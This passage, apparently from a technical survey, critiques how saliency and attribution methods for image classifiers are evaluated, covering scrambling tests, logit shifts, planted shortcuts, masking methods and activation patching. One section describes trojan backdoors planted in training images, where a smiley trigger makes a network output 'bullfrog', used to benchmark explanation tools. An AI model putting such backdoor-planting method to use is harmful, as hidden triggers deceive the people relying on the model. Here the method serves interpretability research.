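where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise the covariance is about zero, and so is the similarity. Noise therefore gets the best possible result, and plain gradients may owe part of their good result to their speckle.

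Scrambling the weights also changes the model less than one might expect. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can either, whether or not its weights are random, so a correct map leaves the lake blank before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are ten times as large. If the strong inputs have a positive combined effect, the weak ones have only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with such connections, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate explanation should stay similar too.

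They also ran an occlusion test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of the scrambling result. Several of these researchers helped invent relevance propagation, so they have a stake in the question, and they concede that occlusion has flaws too. But the argument about noise does not depend on the occlusion results.

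They advise treating scrambling the model's layers as a pass-or-fail check. Users should compare signed scores, scramble all the layers and include images with more than one object. A method whose maps stay the same is unsuitable for that kind of image, but a larger change does not mean a better method.

The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new vision transformer and reported two kinds of correlation. *REPEAT* (2024) used a variant by Hedström and colleagues that needs less computation. It scrambles all the model's weights at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex. A method that outputs pure noise gains no advantage, because its maps are equally complex before and after the scrambling.

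### Shifting the logits

In the scrambling test, the map should change when the network does. One can also change a network's logits without changing any of its predictions, and one would then expect the map to stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that the map can still change.

Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to the logit of every class. The probability of class c becomes

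exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = e^g exp(S_c) / (e^g Σ_k exp(S_k)) = p_c

The factor e^g cancels, so all probabilities stay the same for every image. The gradient of the logit, however, becomes

∇S_c + ∇g

Because g can be any function, it can give this gradient any value.

The earlier zebra score, S = min(1, a + b) + 0.5c, has gradient (0, 0, 0.5) at the photograph. Adding g = a − 0.5c to every class's logit changes the gradient to (1, 0, 0). The map now shows one patch of stripes and no grass, although the classifier's probabilities haven't changed. Deleting pixels and re-running the network has the same problem if one records only a single logit. Deleting the grass used to lower the zebra logit by 0.5 and now leaves it unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend using probability or accuracy to measure the effect of removing pixels.

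*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps computed from probabilities stayed the same. Nobody would build such a network by accident, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g in ordinary networks either.

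Logit gradients usually look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation. They propose that exp(S_c), suitably scaled, acts as a rough model of how common an image is among images of class c, so the gradient points towards more typical images of the class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with an extra term in the loss that made this implicit model more or less accurate. Gradients from networks with a more accurate implicit model were better at identifying pixels that the classifier could do without. They were even better at identifying such pixels for an ordinary network than that network's own gradients were. If this explanation is right, a sensible-looking gradient map may partly show what zebras look like rather than how the classifier tells them from horses.

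Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients at all, which goes further than the argument requires. The gradient of the log-probability,

∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k

is immune to the shift, because the p_k add up to 1 and ∇g cancels. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise favours gradients taken after the softmax. But these gradients shrink towards zero when the classifier is confident, and they are open to a different manipulation. Adding a fast, tiny wave such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, yet can change the derivative by 10.

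Experiments haven't settled whether attribution methods should use logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities, methods like integrated gradients did better with logits, and results for plain gradients fluctuated.

The difference between two logits, such as S_zebra − S_horse, is often a good compromise. A shift common to all logits cancels, and the gradient doesn't vanish merely because the classifier is confident. Users can also check an existing map by subtracting the average of all logits from each logit and computing the map again. The subtraction leaves every probability unchanged, so if the map changes a great deal, much of what the original map showed had no bearing on the classification.

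### Planting a cue

Neither test shows whether a map highlights what the classifier relies on, because for ordinary networks nobody knows what that is. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to rely on a cue they choose.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested saliency maps using trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label. They pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. After training, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog" 96% of the time. The benchmark contains 12 trojans, some of which use a texture or a natural object as the trigger, but they tested saliency maps on the pasted patches, whose position is known exactly.

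They ran 16 attribution methods from a standard software library on images that contained the trigger, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and the area that the trigger patch covered. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. This is a poor result for an easy task, since the images already contained the trigger and the network had learned the association very strongly. A user looking for an unknown fault would usually have no such images.

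The ranking depends on the score, however. When the score is the average absolute difference between map and footprint, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except one nearly always lose to a blank map. The blank map has an unfair advantage here. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map is wrong by only 0.08 on average, and any method that spreads moderate values over the rest of the image does worse. Both scores also penalise a map that marks only the eyes of the smiley, which might be all the network uses and enough to alert a person. The benchmark shows that these maps outline a known cue badly, but it is weaker evidence that they would fail to draw someone's attention to it.

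### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this more practical question in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, images of one class contained a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background that the network could use as a shortcut. They counted a network as reliant on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to images of other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

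They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical.

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
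| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the difference in highlighting between the two cases almost disappeared, and with plain gradients it even reversed. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the classifier uses it. For the blurred background, none of the methods gave a reliable sign, even to someone who knew what to look for.

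If users don't suspect the tag, they may only look at images without it. On those images, the gradient maps of the two kinds of network were only weakly similar (0.37 for bone age), so the shortcut may have left some trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. But such comparisons need a second network known to be free of the shortcut, because someone with only one network can't tell which features of its maps are unusual.

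Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no group clearly rejected the faulty classifier. With a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, against 4 from those who saw no explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only the group that saw TCAV results rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV tests whether a classifier is sensitive to a concept the user names in advance, such as the tag.

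The researchers conclude that saliency maps can at best confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, and only when computed for images that contain the cue and for the class it predicts. But they used a more direct test themselves to find out which networks relied on the tag. They added the tag to images and counted how often the prediction changed. Anyone who suspects that a network relies on a tag can do the same without computing a saliency map.

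### Training a network to have better maps

If a saliency map highlights the background, researchers might try to correct the network by training it to produce maps that highlight the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tests whether this training changes what the network relies on or only how its maps look.

They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background assigned to each class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with different terms added to the loss. Two of these terms acted on the gradient map, one by penalising scores outside the object and the other by matching the map to the object's outline. Two others used the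 outline to alter the training images. One showed the network the object alone, and it worked better than the other, which discouraged confident answers when the object was missing.

Constraining the maps raised the share of attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. The networks trained on the object alone also did better on images that contained only the object and worse on images that contained only the shortcut, so their behaviour had changed. Training on the object alone worked best for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, which can be cut away, and less well for the colour cast, which also covers the object.

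The improvement in the maps was clear for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but weaker for occlusion and other methods that alter the image. In one case with the coloured square, combining all four additions moved the maps towards the object more than it moved the network's behaviour, so the maps looked better but matched the network's sensitivities less well.

The images are artificial, and Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by its accuracy on the same shifted test images, so the small gains are probably somewhat overstated, which strengthens the main result. A good-looking map is no longer independent evidence that a network uses the object once training has rewarded the network for producing such maps.

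### A limit on complete and linear methods

All these tests examine particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the model's output from the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), feature j gets the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

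Suppose that a user wants to know how the output changes when feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value. There are two candidate behaviours, g₀ and g₁. For instance, the output rises with the feature under g₀ and falls under g₁. The user looks only at the attribution and decides by any rule, which may include chance. Let Spec be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave like g₀ near the image, and Sens the same for g₁. The theorem states that

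Spec + Sens ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No rule based on these attributions has a better guarantee.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the image but get the same attributions. We can illustrate this by replacing the zebra classifier's grass term, 0.5c, with min(2c, 1.5 − c). Both terms are 0 for a blank image and 0.5 for the photograph, where c = 1, so both classifiers get the attributions (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) from integrated gradients and from Shapley values. But dimming the grass to c = 0.9 lowers the original classifier's score by 0.05 and raises the new one's by 0.1, so a positive attribution for the grass doesn't show that more grass would raise the score.

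The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the reference must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as a black image does when the question concerns slightly darker pixels. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the image with almost any simple bent shape elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough. Linear models aren't, and these attributions do reveal their behaviour.

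Several uses of attribution are still valid despite this result. The result concerns changes near the image, so it doesn't contradict the true statement that the grass adds 0.5 compared with a blank image in both zebra classifiers. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change matters. Finally, the result describes the worst case, so a network from ordinary training might behave better than the constructed ones.

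Bilodeau and colleagues tried to close this last gap. They proved that, for a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, any complete and linear method gives the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance at predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, or whether the pixel mattered more than most. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the image, also did little better than chance on these images. But few users ask about a single pixel, and the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would do for a whole patch or object.

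### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose the question is whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ, where an effect means a change of at least ε in the output. Assume also that the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. The user tries n random values and reports an effect if any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never gives a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

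1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs find the effect of a single pixel at least 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may vary together, the chance of a useful draw falls to about 0.4¹⁰, and a 90% chance of finding their effect requires roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and L is usually unknown for a deep network.

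Most practical questions are narrow enough to answer without trying every combination of pixel values. For example, someone can test whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis by covering the watermark and running the classifier once more. The result applies only to that image and that way of covering the watermark.

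## Changing the image and running the classifier again

Covering a watermark and running the classifier again takes seconds, but the score can change both because the watermark is gone and because something else has taken its place. A black rectangle in the middle of an X-ray is itself unusual, and the classifier may react to it. The main difficulty in explaining a prediction this way is separating the two effects.

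### The procedure

1. Choose the unit to change: a pixel, a patch, an object, or a property such as fur colour.
2. Choose what replaces it.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the same output as before.
4. Make a control change, with the same size, shape and replacement, somewhere else in the image.

If R is the region of interest and R′ the control region, the effect beyond the control is

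[S(x) − S(x without R)] − [S(x) − S(x without R′)] = S(x without R′) − S(x without R)

Subtracting the score drop for a control region from the drop for the tested region cancels the original image's score, leaving a comparison between two altered images. The effect of the alteration itself should be about the same in both. The control region may contain evidence too, so it is safer to average over several control positions.

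In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) compared two regions of a truck by blurring each one and running the classifier again. Blurring a box chosen with their own method sharply lowered the probability of "truck", but blurring a box over the rear bumper, which a rival attribution method had highlighted, raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Occlusion and random masks

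Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method slides a grey square across the image and runs the classifier again at each position. With a square of 64 by 64 pixels and steps of 8 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 21 positions in each direction, so the classifier runs 441 times. The size of the square limits what occlusion can find, because a square smaller than the object leaves part of the object visible at every position.

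Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once. Their method draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, crops it at a random offset and multiplies the image by the result, so that the hidden parts fade to black. The classifier then scores the masked image. After N masks M₁, …, M_N, the importance of pixel i is

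φᵢ = (1 / (N p)) Σₙ f(x masked by Mₙ) · Mₙ(i)

where f is the class probability and p the average value of a mask, here one half. This estimates the average score over all masks that leave pixel i visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Sarpong and Commey point out that the runs don't depend on one another, so they can proceed in parallel, and that the method needs no gradients.

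In RISE, a pixel with no influence gets the average score over all masks, not zero, so only the differences between values are meaningful. In the zebra example, keeping each patch half the time gives all three patches 1.25, while a patch with no influence would get 1.0. With too few masks, chance differences appear as specks, and Petsiuk and colleagues report noisy maps, especially for images with objects of varying sizes.

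### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi search for the mask instead of drawing it at random. Their mask m has a value between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep) for each pixel. In the deletion version, the search minimises

λ · (area removed) + f(x masked by m)

so it looks for a small region whose removal lowers the class probability a lot. The preservation version minimises λ · (area kept) − f(x masked by m), and so looks for a small region that keeps the probability high. Each step runs the classifier forward to get the probability and backward to get the derivative with respect to the mask, and 300 steps produce one map. For a photograph of a Pekinese, the deletion mask covered the dog's face. Fong and Vedaldi call such regions "minimally sufficient", but deletion tests necessity.

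An unrestricted search for a mask produces artefacts that fool the network. In one photograph, the mask added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimise a coarse mask and enlarge it, penalise differences between neighbouring values, shift the mask by a few random pixels at each step, and replace pixels with a blur rather than a flat colour. These restrictions make artefacts less likely but don't rule them out.

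The weight λ is also arbitrary, since area and probability have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid it by fixing the area. They look for the best mask that keeps 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the image, and report the smallest of these areas at which the logit is at least as high as for the whole image. At 1,600 steps per area, this takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, over thirty times as many as the earlier method. For a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher logit than keeping all of it, so the rest of the image lowered the logit compared with a blurred version. They conclude that no smaller region would have done as well, but this holds only as far as the search found the best mask, and testing six areas locates the minimum only roughly.

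### Minimal regions and degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler, Daniel Kroening and colleagues start from a definition of cause instead of an objective to optimise. In the theory of actual causality, developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, an event can be a cause even if the outcome would have occurred without it, provided that it becomes decisive once certain other things have changed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number. Applied to an image, the responsibility of a region is

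1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other regions that one has to mask before this one becomes decisive. With those k regions masked, the classifier must still give its original answer, and masking this region as well must change it. A region that is decisive by itself has responsibility 1. One of two interchangeable regions has responsibility 1/2, and a region that never becomes decisive has 0.

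*Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) uses this measure to search for small sufficient regions. The algorithm divides the image into a few pieces and runs the classifier on combinations of masked pieces, of which there are only 16 for four pieces, to calculate each piece's responsibility. It then subdivides the pieces that matter and repeats the calculation. Because the result depends on where the first cuts fall, the algorithm starts again with other random divisions and averages the results to rank the pixels. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in that order until the classifier gives its original answer. The number of runs depends on how many pieces stay relevant and how many divisions the user tries.

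The final region is certainly sufficient for that blank background, because the algorithm has checked it by running the classifier. It may not be minimal, because a highly ranked pixel can be unnecessary once others are included. Responsibility is calculated only from the decision, so it depends on the margin by which a class wins. In the zebra example, if the classifier answers "zebra" at a logit of 1 or more, each stripe patch has responsibility 1/2 and the grass has 0. If the threshold is 1.2, the grass has responsibility 1, because removing it alone changes the answer.

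### What to put in the gap

All of these methods share a weakness. A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so "removing" a region means replacing its pixels with other values. The altered image may be off-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), in which case the network's response may not show how it normally works.

Filling part of an image with a flat colour removes all the content there but adds an outline. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region shown on a plain canvas, which a classifier may confidently label "balloon". The colour can also count as evidence for a label, as black does for dark hair.

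Blurring avoids adding sharp edges but leaves information behind. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain. Blurring can therefore make an important region look unimportant.

Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the removed region with plausible content, gives the most natural images. But that content may include the feature under test, as when the model redrew the mouths in the smiling portraits with smiles. The result then depends on how predictable the region was from the rest of the image, as well as on how much the classifier relies on it. To test a particular feature, one has to check that the inpainted image lacks it.

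No replacement for the original pixels is neutral for every question, so an effect that appears with black, grey and blurred fills is better evidence than one that appears with a single fill.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much damage the replacement does. They progressively removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but for a small vision transformer they deleted the corresponding patch tokens before the first attention layer. Attention accepts any number of tokens, and the remaining tokens keep their position information, so the transformer can process an image with patches missing rather than replaced.

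With half of each image blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which reasonably describe a grid of black squares. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, so losing the object can't explain most of the change. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the ResNet's new predictions had little to do with the original class. The transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

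For the ResNet, other flat colours and random noise gave much the same results as black. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and people could still roughly identify images that were blurred all over.

The bias also affects explanations. To fit its linear model, LIME runs the network on copies of an image with random sets of patches hidden. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 such copies and repeated the process with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top patches under two different colours overlapped hardly more than two random selections would, so filling patches with black instead of white can produce an unrelated explanation of the same prediction.

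They also blacked out patches selected by LIME, by an optimised mask or at random, and the ResNet's answers changed at about the same rate in all three cases. The explanations may have been worthless, but the black squares may also have hidden the difference between good and bad selections.

The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further, so both factors matter. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that transformers can discard tokens without causing any missingness bias, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that the bias becomes small. Training a transformer with half its patches missing hardly changed how it responded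 to missing patches, which suggests that it had little bias to begin with. The same training changed the ResNet a great deal and made its LIME explanations clearly better than random ones, but those explanations describe the retrained network rather than the one a user wanted to understand.

Deleting tokens also has limits. It removes whole patches, so removing an object with an irregular outline also removes some of its surroundings. Optimising a mask also requires values between 0 and 1 to compute derivatives, but a token can only be kept or deleted.

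### When the same evidence appears twice

A good replacement doesn't help if a second region carries the same evidence. As in the zebra example, removing either region alone leaves the score unchanged, so a heatmap made from single deletions is blank in both places.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) examines PRUE, a network that marks crop fields in satellite images. PRUE receives two pictures of the same land, one from the planting season and one from the harvest season. Hiding areas of "complex cultivation" in either picture had almost no effect on the predicted probability of a field, but hiding them in both had a large effect. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that such land changes its appearance between seasons. A simpler explanation also fits these results, which is that the network needs only one of the two pictures and can use either. PRUE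 labels every pixel instead of the whole image, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier.

Testing pairs would reveal this, at a price. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and evidence that appears three times needs triples. The methods above differ in how they avoid the full count:

- RISE hides about half the image each time, so two distant regions are both missing in roughly a quarter of the masks, and both get credit.
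- A deletion mask can cover both regions at once, while a preservation mask will tend to keep only one and leave the other blank.
- Responsibility marks both with 1/2, provided that the search tries the right combination.

When a photograph contains an obvious repetition, such as two dogs or a watermark in two corners, it is worth deleting both copies together before concluding that neither matters.

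### From regions to properties

The shape of a dog's head and the colour of its fur occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap can't show which of them affected the classification. Testing one property requires changing it and leaving the rest of the region as it was.

One way to do this is to make a counterfactual, a realistic version of the photograph that is altered as little as possible but receives a different label. It shows a change that is enough to flip the prediction, but not which part of the change mattered. If the counterfactual turns a red metal ball brown, the prediction may have depended on the presence of a red object, a red metal object or the absence of a brown one.

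In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) use counterfactuals to generate hypotheses, which they then test. A vision-language model describes the difference between each photograph and its counterfactual, and a language model looks for patterns in the descriptions. An editing model then adds the suspected property to images without it and removes it from images with it. For a classifier trained to detect red metal objects, removing red objects changed the output, but adding red objects that weren't metal did not, so the hypothesis "red object" was only partly right. The test assumes that editing leaves other properties largely unchanged.

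### Changing fur colour by degrees

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a property in small steps instead of switching it on or off. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and gradually increase how strongly it follows the instruction. In their main example, they produce 92 versions of one photograph, from almost unchanged to one with fully black fur, and the classifier scores each version. Gradual edits can reveal effects that comparing only the first and last versions would miss. For instance, an age classifier might give a higher age as brown hair turns grey, then a lower one as it becomes platinum blond.

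Their score is the average size of the slope along the series:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |dF/dx at step i|

where F is the classifier's output, x is the strength of the edit and n is the number of steps. The slopes come from differences between neighbouring images, so the method needs no access to the classifier's internals. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step. A permutation test shuffles the outputs 10,000 times to check whether their order matters.

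The method was tested on three networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on all the training images, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Score for one light-furred dog | Prediction flips for that dog | Average score, all dark-furred cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 90.7% | 0.0099 | No | 0.0015 |
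| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.0047 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.0031 |

The flips identify the two biased networks, but the score for the single dog barely distinguishes them from the third. The score adds up movement in either direction, so an output that rises and falls without crossing the decision threshold can score nearly as high as one that crosses it. The curve of outputs is therefore more informative than the score alone. The average over many cats separates the networks better. The permutation test doesn't separate them, because it tests whether a change is systematic, not whether it is large. It found a significant effect in all three networks, even for a background edit with a score of 0.00006.

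Penzel and Denzler also tested how well the score and attribution methods predicted which edits would flip a network's answer. For the network trained on dark cats, the score was right 84% of the time, against 68% for the best attribution method, occlusion. The comparison heavily favours the score, which is computed from the same series of outputs in which a flip would appear. The attribution methods predicted flips from the difference between two heatmaps.

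### Did the edit change only the fur?

The fur edits looked right in the examples that Penzel and Denzler checked by eye, but the background edits often went wrong. In one case from their supplement, the editing model was told to darken the background and keep the fur as it was, but it changed the animal more than the background. In another case, the background changed correctly but a different animal appeared in front of it. If the classifier's output changes on such images, the change can't be attributed to the lighting.

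The researchers replaced these edits with a simple filter that darkens or brightens pixels near the edge of the picture, assuming that the animal is in the middle. Even then, the network trained on all colours mistook some dogs for cats at the strongest settings, perhaps because the filter had altered the animals too. They conclude that a person still has to inspect the edited images.

Edits made without a generative model are easier to trust. In photographs of skin, coloured patches often appear next to harmless moles, and a classifier can learn them as a shortcut. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, at increasing opacity, leaving every pixel outside the patch unchanged. A ResNet-18 trained on data with this correlation scored 0.0053, against 0.0006 for one trained without patches, and on average the first network's prediction changed from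 melanoma to harmless.

One experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, avoided editing by photographing toy animals on a turntable from all sides. CLIP matched the toys with their correct names best from the side and worst from the front or back. Each toy stayed the same as it turned, so a change of object can't explain the result. However, few properties of a real photograph can be tested this cleanly.

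### Hide and Seek

The methods in the last two sections need an editing model or an experimenter who can stage the change. Hide and Seek, the method of Tokas and colleagues, goes back to masking, but the user names a concept in words and the software finds it. It works in five steps:

1. SigLIP, a vision-language model, turns a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" into a vector.
2. The software picks the 50 images in a collection that match the vector best.
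3. In each image, it selects the patches whose match is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, about 7% of them.
4. It hides these patches with one of seven fills: black, white, an average colour, noise, blur, blurred noise or a reversed hue. It picks the fill that moves SigLIP's representation of the image most directly away from the concept.
5. It runs the classifier on both versions and records the drop in the class probability.

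This takes 100 runs of the classifier per concept. A concept's overall score is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so a small but steady effect can rank above a larger one that varies between images. This matters to someone who wants to know how much a concept changes the predictions.

The fill was chosen based on its effect on SigLIP's output rather than on the output of the classifier under study. A fill that keeps SigLIP from detecting a smile may still create a grid-like pattern that affects a ResNet's output. Hiding the same number of patches elsewhere with the same fill would show how much of the drop comes from the masking itself.

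Tokas and colleagues compared their ranking of concepts with a reference ranking obtained by blacking out regions that people or a segmentation model had outlined. On portraits, their ranking for a ResNet-18 had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the reference, compared with 0.32 for the concept test TCAV. On everyday scenes, the correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.17 for the best competing method. But the reference ranking itself comes from masking, so the comparison favours methods that mask.

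The researchers acknowledge this problem, so they planted a shortcut. They added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a network at each level. The more often the block appeared, the more the networks relied on it and the worse they did without it. As this reliance grows, an attribution method should give less weight to real concepts such as hair or glasses. The average size of Hide and Seek's scores fell as the networks' performance without the block fell, with correlations of 0.85 on portraits and 0.82 on scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. The paper is inconsistent about how these were calculated. The text describes a correlation between the scores and accuracy on clean images over four levels, while the table's caption refers to the gap between clean and shortcut accuracy over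 eleven.

Even on the most favourable reading, this test is coarse, because it reduces each network to one average and does not check whether the ranking of concepts is right. The coloured block was not among the concepts, so the result doesn't show that Hide and Seek would find a shortcut nobody had thought of. Plain occlusion of the same regions would probably pass too, since a network that depends on the block should react less when hair or glasses are hidden.

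Hide and Seek also can't isolate a property within a region. Covering the mouth removes a smile together with any lipstick or moustache, so a drop in the probability of "male" doesn't show which of them the classifier used. The software makes the concept vectors more distinct, which helps it choose patches but doesn't separate what those patches contain. To attribute the drop to the smile, one would have to edit the expression without changing the lipstick or moustache, then run the classifier again.

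## Changing activations inside the network

Two portraits that differ only in the smile show whether a classifier responds to smiles, and activation patching can use the same pair to show where in the network the difference takes effect. An investigator copies an activation from the run on one portrait into the run on the other and records how the output changes. Most of the advice on this method comes from work on language models, but the operation is the same in an image classifier.

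### The patching procedure

1. Choose two images that differ in one respect and get different scores. One is the clean image (the smiling portrait) and the other the corrupted image (the neutral one).
2. Run the classifier on both and store the activations at every layer.
3. Choose a component and a layer, such as the patch tokens over the mouth after layer 4.
4. Run the corrupted image again up to that layer, replace the chosen activation with the stored one from the clean run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
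5. Compare the output with those of the two original runs.
6. Repeat for other components and layers.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect as a fraction of the difference between the two original runs:

effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

D is a logit difference, here the "smiling" logit minus the "neutral" logit. Suppose the clean image has logits of 4 and 1, so D is 3, and the corrupted image has logits of 1 and 4, so D is −3. If patching the mouth tokens raises D from −3 to 1.5, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the patch restores D to its clean value, and 0 means that it leaves D unchanged.

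A patch that merely damages the network can also get a high score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so anything that makes the output less certain raises the logit difference. If a patch sets both logits to 0, D rises from −3 to 0 and the effect is 0.5, although the network can no longer distinguish the two answers. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the "smiling" logit has fallen from 1 to 0.

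Patching traces only what differs between the two images. Both portraits show a face under the same lighting, so components that detect faces have similar activations in both runs, and swapping them has little effect even if the classifier depends on them heavily. Finding these components would require a second pair of images, such as a face and an empty background.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large components, such as everything the network stores at one position after one layer, then moving to smaller ones. The finest version, path patching, changes only what one component passes to one other component. Vi-CD extracts circuits from vision transformers at this level of single connections. Fine searches are slow, since testing each of 196 patch tokens at each of 12 layers takes 2,352 patched runs for one pair of images.

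### Zero, an average or a value from another image

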